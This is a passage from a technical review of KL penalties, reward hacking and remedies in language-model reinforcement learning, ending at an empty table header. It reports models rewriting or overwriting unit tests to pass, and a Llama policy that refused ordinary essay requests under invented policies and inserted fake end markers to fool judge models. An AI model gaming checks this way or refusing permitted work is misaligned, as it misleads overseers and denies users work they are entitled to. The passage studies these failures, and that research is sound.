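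A kind or encouraging teacher might well receive positive replies, but the policy with 20 nats said nothing, which was a simpler way to get reward. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which further silence was likely under the reference too. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns and hence more reward. The policy with 10 nats did not have enough budget for the whole change, but it used almost all of it to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

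GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat policy | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat policy | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

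Training made the teacher worse under both KL budgets, and more so under the looser one. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty turns were about as frequent for the 10-nat policy and more frequent for the 20-nat policy. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an episode, because the average per token can be small even when behaviour has changed permanently.

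The researchers also find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you". Completely adopting a behaviour that the reference shows once in about 22,000 conversations moves a policy 10 nats from the reference. If the researchers are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from the people whose text the imitator had learned from.

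The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can redirect an imitator to simple behaviour with only a small, one-off increase in KL divergence, but it does not test whether the best reward-seeking policies are simple to describe. Silence is simple, but it earned reward only because of how this sentiment score treats empty text. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy had learned too little, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

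Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, is worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the reference keep zero probability. Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that developers should abandon KL divergence for another common measure.

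### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the reference with a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a programmer with a failing test corrects the code 70% of the time and asks a colleague 30% of the time. Under a second, the programmer corrects the code 60% of the time, asks a colleague 30% of the time and deletes the test 10% of the time. The imitator then gives correcting the code 60%, asking a colleague 30% and deleting the test zero. These probabilities add up to 90%, and in the remaining 10% of cases the system asks a person what to do.

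If the set contains the true description of the demonstrators, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. A policy's KL divergence from the demonstrators is then no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator, so any limit the policy meets relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrators. The policy also has no chance of taking an action that the demonstrators would never take.

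The guarantee requires a set broad enough to include the truth, and a broader set produces more disagreement and more requests for help. These requests become rarer, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite, but there can still be many of them. A system that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the condition and make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps. An agent working faster than people can answer would often have to wait.

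Nobody yet knows a practical way to build the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approximating the set of hypotheses with a group of models may be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The guarantee also applies only to things the demonstrators would never do. If some of them occasionally cheat, an accurate imitator will too.

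### When the reference has learned to cheat

Developers often fine-tune a model on the outputs of a stronger one before reinforcement learning, so cheating demonstrators are a practical problem. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Countdown-Code*. Each task asks the model for an arithmetic expression that uses every given number once and equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test. It can solve the problem, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, so the researchers can measure hacking exactly.

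They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally rewrote the test when it could not find a solution. The filter kept these outputs because it used the same flawed reward as the later training.

Only two of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. These models still almost never hacked at the start, but most began to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Some smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B remained near zero, so contaminated data do not always lead to hacking.

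In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained with 5% hacks were the slowest to start hacking. At that share, one model levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%, compared with around half at the larger shares. Another reached about 80% whatever the share. Since the dataset size was fixed, the proportion of hacks must account for the differences.

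The fine-tuning data also seem to have influenced which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test in almost every hack, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead of the test file. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

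When the fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy, a KL penalty does not discourage cheating at the rate that model already cheats. If the reference cheats 1.2% of the time, raising the rate to 96% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.1 nats, compared with 13.1 nats if it cheats one time in a million. Cheating already present in the reference before reinforcement learning begins can therefore remove most of the distance that was supposed to protect the policy.

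Removing every hack from the data before fine-tuning worked much better than the default filter. When Khalifa and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. This method needs a reliable check of correctness, but only once and on a fixed set of examples. Such a check is easy for arithmetic but much harder for open-ended work.

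Hacking also spread to tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, a language-model monitor flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as hacks before this training and 38% afterwards. The models had learned to rewrite tests, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the answers to visible tests. A developer who used such a model as the next reference would carry the hacking into tasks where nobody had looked for it.

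### Why an ordinary penalty failed on the same task

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested KL penalties on Countdown-Code in *Right in the Right Way*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of them hacks, then ran reinforcement learning with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The hacking rate ended above 96% at all three settings.

One proposed explanation for reward hacking under a KL penalty is that the penalty works on individual tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole output. A hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. This explanation is incomplete, because the token-level divergences, averaged over the policy's own outputs, add up to the KL divergence of the whole output. If the reference almost never produced hacked answers, making them common would require a large divergence at some of their tokens.

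The experiment's settings explain much more. If the reference hacked as often as its demonstrations did, raising the hacking rate from 10% to 96% would require a KL divergence of only about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty would subtract just 0.02 from the reward. The experiment therefore shows that penalties of the usual size cannot prevent a hack that the reference already produces, but it doesn't show what a much stronger penalty would do.

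Even a strong penalty doesn't remove hacks that earn the same reward as honest solutions, because it keeps the two in the same proportion as in the reference. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and cheats 10% of the time, the best policy at any small β solves it 67% of the time and cheats 33% of the time. If the reference can hardly ever solve the problem, nearly all of the policy's passing answers are hacks.

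Training can end up better or worse than this proportion. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that learning from many prompts with one shared network suppresses hacking in some conditions and amplifies it in others. In a condition where sharing suppressed hacking, raising β to 0.3 removed the benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference's mixture of honest and hacked answers, which contained more hacking than training would have produced without the penalty. A penalty helps against hacking only when the reference's mixture contains less hacking than training would otherwise produce.

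### Holding something else close

Damani and colleagues propose VARL, a different way to keep a policy close to good examples. They train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish these demonstrations from the policy's outputs, and they keep training it as the policy changes. An output's reward is the verifier's 0 or 1 multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. An answer that passes the verifier but looks unlike the demonstrations therefore earns little.

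On Countdown-Code, VARL reduced hacking to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to what training on the true reward achieved. Hacking began to spread around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. The researchers suspect that once hacks became common in the policy's outputs, the discriminator learned to treat a hack as a sign that an output was not a demonstration. This can work even though some demonstrations were hacks, because the outputs of a policy that hacks much more than 10% of the time are easy to tell apart from the demonstrations.

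When Damani and colleagues added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a hack could still receive the verifier's full point after the discriminator had detected it, and results on Countdown-Code were much worse. The discriminator's performance also depends on what it compares. In a story-writing task, it did badly on full texts, where it relied heavily on length, and better on short descriptions of plot, style and tone.

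VARL used human demonstrations in its other two tasks, bug fixing and story writing. In bug fixing, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits close in size to human repairs. Training on the verifier alone also raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, stronger KL penalties kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the improvement in quality. VARL achieved a better combination of quality and closeness to human stories.

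But a discriminator is also a learned score, so a capable policy may find outputs that fool it. Retraining it continuously makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A policy could also learn hacks that match honest work in every feature the discriminator examines. Damani and colleagues say that their results do not mean VARL will always prevent hacking, and that keeping the training stable took engineering effort.

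*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to the prompt. A language model predicts each next token in the user's prompt, even though it does not have to write the prompt. Reinforcement learning can change these predictions because it changes the network that makes them. The penalty keeps them close to the reference model's predictions and does not constrain the response.

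On three tasks where ordinary training produced hacking rates of up to 100%, the prompt-only penalty kept them below 3%, even though it does not directly limit the outputs that contain the hack. It did this without changing the reward, and accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved.

The researchers argue that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task. They support this with two experiments on the network's *activations*, the internal values it computes as it processes and generates text. Adjusting activations on the prompt gave a better trade-off between hacking and accuracy than adjusting them on the response. Copying prompt activations from one model to another could also transfer hacking or reduce it. Both experiments intervene on the model, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

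Three tasks are too few to show that the method works generally. It also lacks the worst-case guarantee of a density cap, since a policy could in principle give any response while leaving its predictions on the prompt unchanged. There is also no obvious reason it would help if the reference already treated a task as an invitation to cheat, as it might after contaminated fine-tuning.

Constraining other quantities may also help. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained larger gains from comparing the situations a policy reaches than from replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts changes to the network's weights to directions associated with clean training. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed hacking and better preserved task performance.

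These methods were tested on different tasks and models, so their hacking rates can't show which works best. But on Countdown-Code, raising the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.01 left hacking above 96%, while cleaning the fine-tuning data or adding a discriminator almost eliminated it. The choice of what to constrain, and to which reference, can therefore matter at least as much as the strength of the constraint. A developer who relies on a KL penalty needs evidence about how often the reference cheats before inferring anything about safety from β.

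## Whether the reward can be made accurate enough as optimisation strengthens

A KL penalty is used mainly to limit the damage from errors in the reward, so a developer who eliminated those errors could drop the penalty. The reward may not need to be perfect, however. Optimisation exploits outputs that the reward overrates, whereas underrating a good output only means that the policy may miss it. A reward model whose errors were nearly all underestimates might therefore be safe to optimise hard.

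### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Ordinary training fits a reward model to the comparisons in its dataset and does nothing to control its scores for unfamiliar outputs. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, add a stage that lowers those scores before the policy is trained. For each prompt, their method draws 64 outputs from the supervised fine-tuned model and picks the one that the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to minimise

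[ average score of the picked outputs − average score of the reference policy's outputs ] + w · (error in predicting the human preferences)

where w sets how firmly the preference data hold the scores in place. The method repeats these steps as the scores change. If people preferred an output in the dataset, lowering its score makes the predictions worse. If no comparison bears on the output, lowering its score costs nothing.

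In the earlier example of the crashing program, the reward model gives a vague answer 0, a correct one 1 and a flattering but wrong one 3. Suppose the dataset shows that people prefer the correct answer to the vague one but contains no flattering answers. Best-of-64 returns the flattering answer 47% of the time, so the method lowers that answer's score until it no longer beats the correct one. With both answers scored at 1, the best policy at a penalty coefficient β of 0.5 gives the flattering answer 2% of the time instead of 54%, and the average true reward is 0.79 instead of −0.15. Weakening the penalty further now raises the average true reward, which approaches 0.95 as β approaches zero.

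Xu and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the Pythia summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
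| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a useless policy, while the pessimistic one produced the best policy in the table. A large KL divergence is therefore not a reliable sign of reward hacking. But the best policy beat the ordinary reward model with a penalty by only 0.6 points, so on this task pessimism made the penalty unnecessary but improved the result only slightly. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the researchers could measure the true reward directly. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for penalised PPO.

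Pessimism builds much of the conservatism into the reward. The training objective compares the selected outputs with the reference policy's, and the method's theoretical guarantee covers only policies that the preference data cover well. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including those that people have clearly endorsed, while a pessimistic reward discourages departures that lack support in the data. Discouraging unsupported departures is a better target, which explains why adding a KL penalty made the results worse.

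It is less clear why the method worked at such a distance from the reference. Best-of-64 moves at most about 3.2 nats from the model it samples, but the final policy moved 114 nats. The method could have sampled only a few of the outputs this policy later produced, so its success must depend on the lowered scores generalising to outputs it never tested. A stronger policy might find overrated outputs that a 1-billion-parameter model missed. Pessimism also does not correct mistaken labels. If labellers had preferred the flattering answer, the preference data would have kept its score high.

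### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A developer can also leave the proxy reward as it is and look for a policy that does well under every true reward consistent with it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy and assume that the developer knows the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's behaviour. Training then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across all true rewards that have this correlation.

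The adversary's problem has an exact solution. Let m be the rise in average proxy reward over the reference, in standard deviations, and χ² the chi-squared divergence from the reference. The smallest possible gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

Liu and colleagues began with uncertainty about the reward and did not aim to keep the policy close to the reference, but they too arrived at a penalty for distance from it. Their penalty is milder than the one Laidlaw and colleagues derived because it subtracts m², the smallest chi-squared divergence that could produce the policy's gain in proxy reward, and so penalises only divergence beyond that minimum.

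In the crashing-program example, exactly two reward functions have the right mean, spread and correlation with the proxy. One is the true reward. The other assigns the flattering answer a reward of about 5.2, far more than any other answer. The robust policy, which has the best worst case across the two, gives the correct answer 93% of the time and the flattering one 7%, for an average true reward of 0.86. With a KL penalty, the average true reward never exceeds about 0.48, however strong the penalty. The KL-penalised policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its proxy score, which favours an overrated outlier. The robust policy's factors rise linearly and are 0, 2.4 and 7.1 for scores of 0, 1 and 3.

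The example is a favourable case because it assumes that the developer knows the correlation exactly, and the correlation is as hard to measure here as it is for the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. The method also avoids any action that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the adversary can make such an action. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five test environments, but this kind of robustness gives no way to move beyond the reference policy's range of behaviour.

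Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for whatever the true reward turns out to be. They think worst-case reward is the wrong quantity to protect. Suppose two answers have proxy scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the errors in the two scores could total as much as 1. Protecting the worst-case reward means choosing each answer half the time, which ignores the proxy's ranking. Minimising the worst-case regret means choosing the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time, which allows for error but still uses the ranking.

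Wang and colleagues tested this with a 500-million-parameter Qwen policy and a proxy that agreed with a held-out gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. Gold reward peaked at 1.43 above the starting policy with their method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with worst-case reward. Four other remedies, including averaging several reward models, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. These peaks don't show how quickly each method deteriorates afterwards, and they acknowledge that all of the methods can deteriorate after drifting too far.

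In the same paper, they call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward. Their benchmark doesn't test this judgement, since none of the runs used an explicit KL penalty. Their own method also relies on distance from the reference policy. It allows for larger reward errors as the policy's KL divergence grows, on the grounds that a reward model becomes less trustworthy further from the reference. Regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a bad choice, so it suits a developer who wants good average quality better than one who wants to avoid a rare disaster.

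### Judges that write out their reasoning

Making the reward more accurate might help more than hedging against its errors. Developers increasingly use language models as judges for tasks that no program can check, and judges that reason before scoring usually do better on static tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether that advantage holds when a policy trains against the judge.

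The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges learned from both the scores and the gold judge's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

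Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the reward, with the training judge's score near its maximum and the gold judge's score falling. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later. For policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score instead rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply.

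This result was a success by the standard of every gold-reward experiment described so far, but the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse requests and praise its own refusals. Asked for a 350-word essay on the habits a person should change to become successful, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and the text of an invented policy that banned this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

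The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even though its instructions were to check for text designed to win a high score. Further changes to the instructions did not help. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's outputs with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts by inserting false end-of-text markers and extra requirements that its own answer met.

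The reasoning judges' accuracy cannot explain the difference in outcomes.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deception |
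| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High, through deception |

Only the two judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores, even though one of them, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, had the lowest agreement of the five. A plausible explanation is that copying the reasoning also copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit them in the small judge could exploit them in the large one too. The scores alone therefore did not reveal the failure. A training judge that copied the gold judge less closely would have led to ordinary hacking, which would have shown up in the gold score.

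This finding casts some doubt on other experiments that use a model as the final judge, including the summarisation results of Xu and colleagues. But their policy never trained against its final judge or a copy of it, so it could have learned to deceive that judge only by accident.

The study's finding that KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not stop the hacking comes from one pairing, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with the Llama policy. None of these weights is very strong. GRPO rescales rewards so that one standard deviation is roughly one unit, so at a weight of 0.1 an improvement of that size offsets the penalty for ten nats of KL divergence. If Llama originally produced a particular hack once in a million outputs, adopting it completely would add 13.8 nats, for a penalty of only about 1.4 standard deviations of reward. The sweep shows that penalties in the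 usual range failed, but not whether a much stronger one would have stopped the hacking or how much useful learning it would have prevented. The researchers did not test a penalty with the reasoning judges.

The deception appeared only after hundreds of steps, so stopping early would have avoided it. But a developer watching the gold score would have had no reason to stop.

### Why accuracy is the wrong single target

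Reward models can also fail because the policy learns from them too slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but this affects training because a policy learns from differences between the scores of the outputs it produces. The researchers measure those differences by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs.

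As the reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times larger. This holds for both the proxy and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

Suppose a policy gives poor answers half the time, good answers almost half the time, and an excellent answer once in a million attempts. One reward model scores these 0, 0.01 and 1, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0, which ranks only one of the three pairs correctly. The second model's rewards have nearly 10,000 times the variance, so the minimum training time with the first is about 21 times longer. For a while, the less accurate model improves the policy more, because it quickly moves the policy from poor answers to good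 ones.

The advantage doesn't last under strong optimisation. A policy trained long enough on the second reward model settles on answers that are only good, while one trained on the first learns to give excellent ones. High reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward is accurate, so accuracy matters more the longer a developer plans to train.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy reward led to better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy separated the policy's outputs more clearly. They also prove that the best reward model for training one policy can work poorly for another, because the two policies produce different outputs. A single accuracy figure for a reward model therefore leaves out how clearly it separates the outputs of the particular policy being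 trained.

The same theory applies to a perfect verifier. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a verifier that returns 0 or 1 has a reward variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.09 on a problem the policy solves one time in ten and about 0.000001 on one it solves once in a million attempts. In the second case, the policy gets almost nothing to learn from, even though every reward is correct. An accurate reward would remove the reason for conservative optimisation, but rare successes would still be hard to find.

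### How verifiers go wrong

Verifiers such as unit tests and answer matches appeal to developers because, unlike a learned reward, they have no training data for a policy to stray from. But they still check a stand-in for what the developer wants, such as whether a test passes, so a policy can satisfy them without doing the task. In the Countdown-Code experiments, for instance, models rewrote the test file so that it always passed.

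The effect of a verifier's errors depends on whether a policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Random errors slow learning because the gap is 0.8 instead of 1, but training still favours right answers, so they don't change what the policy learns.

Now suppose the verifier also passes every answer that overwrites the test. Such an answer earns 1, while an honest correct answer still earns 0.9 on average because the verifier fails some correct answers. Under the optimal penalised policy, this difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of these hacks to honest correct answers by exp(0.1/β), which is about 12 at β = 0.04 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

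Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. In *Steering RL Training*, the coding experiment by Wong and co-authors, the share of outputs that overwrote the test function rose from 0.09% to 79%. If overwriting were the only source of error, the same tests would score more than 99.9% of the starting model's outputs correctly but only about a fifth of the trained model's.

An obvious remedy is to add a detector for the hack and subtract a penalty from the reward of any output it flags. The table shows how detectors of different accuracy would change the incentives, assuming each makes random mistakes and is equally accurate on hacks and honest answers. The middle columns give the average reward when the penalty is 1.

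| Detector accuracy | Hack | Correct honest answer | Wrong honest answer | Penalty at which hacking stops beating a wrong honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

A penalty of 1 cancels the reward from hacking if the detector is perfect. If the detector is less accurate, hacking earns less than solving the problem honestly but more than failing honestly. This matters most on hard problems, where the policy is unlikely to succeed honestly. A large enough penalty makes hacking earn less than an honest failure even at 70% accuracy, and an honest correct answer still earns one point more than an honest wrong one. However, the detector would penalise 30% of honest answers, which adds noise to the reward.

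Real detectors probably make systematic mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks but always misses those written in a certain way. If these start as a tenth of the hacks in the coding experiment, they make up 0.009% of outputs, and raising them to 79% takes at least 6.8 nats, compared with 5.0 nats for the hack without a detector. A detector that always misses the same 30% of hacks adds only about 1 nat. In both cases, training punishes the hacks the detector catches and rewards the ones it misses. A random error rate of 30% can therefore be less dangerous than a blind spot covering 10% of hacks, and a test of overall accuracy does not distinguish random errors from blind spots.

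### Accurate everywhere, or only where the policy goes

Those who doubt that rewards can ever be accurate enough usually have in mind a reward that stays fixed while optimisation grows stronger, as in Marklund and colleagues' argument about fixed proxies and catastrophe. A fixed reward has to be right about every output the policy might reach, including outputs unlike anything in its training data.

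The opposing view is that training scores only the outputs that the current policy produces, so a reward error on other outputs does no harm until the policy starts producing them. On this view, the reward can be wrong almost everywhere as long as developers correct each error before the policy reaches it. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead because the benchmark's outputs can differ substantially from the current policy's. Xu and colleagues, who worked with a fixed dataset, note that collecting preferences during training can overcome the limits of such a dataset, at a higher cost.

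How much this saves depends on how far the policy moves between checks. The earlier bound of 3/N for a clean sample of N outputs applies here too, so if further training makes no output more than k times as likely, the rate of overrated outputs afterwards stays below about 3k/N. If the reference completes a task once in a million attempts, a 90% success rate requires a density ratio of 900,000. To reach that ratio in a single stage of training and keep overrated outputs below 1%, a developer would have to check 270 million outputs in advance. Six stages that each allow a tenfold increase can reach the same ratio, and each needs only 3,000 checked outputs, or 18,000 in total.

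This is a strong argument for correcting the reward as the policy moves, but the saving depends on limiting each stage to a tenfold increase over the last policy that the developer checked. Without that limit, the policy could move beyond the checked region before anyone collected new labels. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, correction came too late for policies that had already overoptimised, which did not recover when the researchers retrained the reward model. Correction during training is therefore itself a form of conservative optimisation, with a series of checked references in place of a fixed one.

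The amount of checking needed also depends on the harm a developer is willing to risk. A 1% rate of overrated outputs may be acceptable in a writing assistant. For an action too dangerous to allow more than once in a million outputs, every stage would need the 30 million clean samples calculated earlier, which is more than people could plausibly label.

These checks all assume that the checker can recognise a bad output. In the study of reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's own outputs throughout training and rated the deceptive ones highly, so more of its labels would have reinforced the error. People who read the outputs saw the problem at once, because it is easy to tell a refusal from an essay. That advantage shrinks as policies take on work that people cannot easily judge, such as long proofs or large changes to unfamiliar code. On such work, a developer could collect fresh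 labels at every stage and still reward bad outputs.

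## What frontier reasoning-model training does, and what each view predicts

Developers of reasoning models avoid much of the labelling problem by training against verifiers. Recent technical reports show that most of them train without a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy. How far this supports the critics depends on why developers dropped the penalty and how they still constrain training.

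### Published recipes from 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Rewards were based on whether final answers in mathematics were correct, whether code passed test cases, and whether responses followed the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

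DeepSeek kept a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. These settings hardly restrained the policy. Because GRPO rescales rewards, the policy could move 1,000 nats from its current reference before the penalty outweighed one standard deviation of reward. It could also drift further over the whole run, which contained 26 intervals of 400 steps, each with its own reference.

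The penalty was weaker still on hard problems. Lambert explains that GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem and divided the rewards by their standard deviation, but did not divide the penalty. A right answer therefore ends up two points ahead of a wrong one if eight of the 16 are right, but 4.1 points ahead if only one is. In the second case, the penalty per nat of divergence is about half as large relative to the advantage of a right answer.

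DeepSeek also set a loose limit on individual updates. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, a token could become 11 times as likely before the algorithm stopped rewarding further increases, compared with a typical limit of 1.2 times. The researchers found that a tighter limit could remove the learning signal from many tokens and reduce performance, while a looser one could make training unstable.

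R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Ziegler and colleagues had relied on the KL penalty to keep text coherent. For R1, DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for staying in the target language. That reward slightly lowered performance, so DeepSeek accepted a small alignment tax.

DeepSeek was much more cautious with learned rewards. It used no reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training and retraining the reward models was expensive. For general requests, it trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, ranked for helpfulness by an earlier DeepSeek model, and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. R1's last reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the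 final 400, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek therefore limited optimisation against its learned rewards by keeping it short. It says it left most settings in that stage unchanged and mentions no increase in β. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty gave no more gold reward than stopping an unpenalised run early.

Two open recipes from 2025 dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to diverge significantly from its initial version, so the penalty is unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero used standard PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term, and reports that this was enough for accuracy and response length to keep growing.

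### Published recipes from 2026

*GLM-5* (2026) is the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For reasoning training, the developers adapted an existing method and removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". They focused on mathematics and science problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could solve. Critics expect a KL penalty to do the most harm on such problems.

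A later stage trained GLM-5 on general requests such as writing and role-play. Its reward combined fixed rules, models that output a score directly, and language models that write an evaluation. The developers consider the scoring models easier to hack and the language models more robust but noisier. They may be too confident in written evaluations, given the Llama policy that learned to deceive a reasoning judge. They do not say whether this stage used a KL penalty.

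GLM-5's training did end with a strong pull towards earlier models. Because each stage could erode skills from the one before, the developers finished with *on-policy distillation*, in which the policy generates outputs and earlier checkpoints act as teachers. The learning signal for each token is

log( π_teacher / π )

The average of this over the policy's own outputs is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so the last stage minimises that divergence and has no other reward. It restores skills after training has moved the policy, whereas a penalty restrains the movement as it happens. The teachers include checkpoints that had already been through reinforcement learning, so this stage could also restore any reward hacking they had learned.

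*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time. According to Lambert, the company's training recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report trying a KL penalty in *Tmax*, a smaller open project that trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks through a computer terminal. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses milder but lowered the reward, the same trade-off that Lambert, a co-author, describes, so they set β to zero. They did not publish the coefficient they had tried or the scores, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

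| Recipe | Penalty towards a reference | Limit on each update |
|---|---|---|
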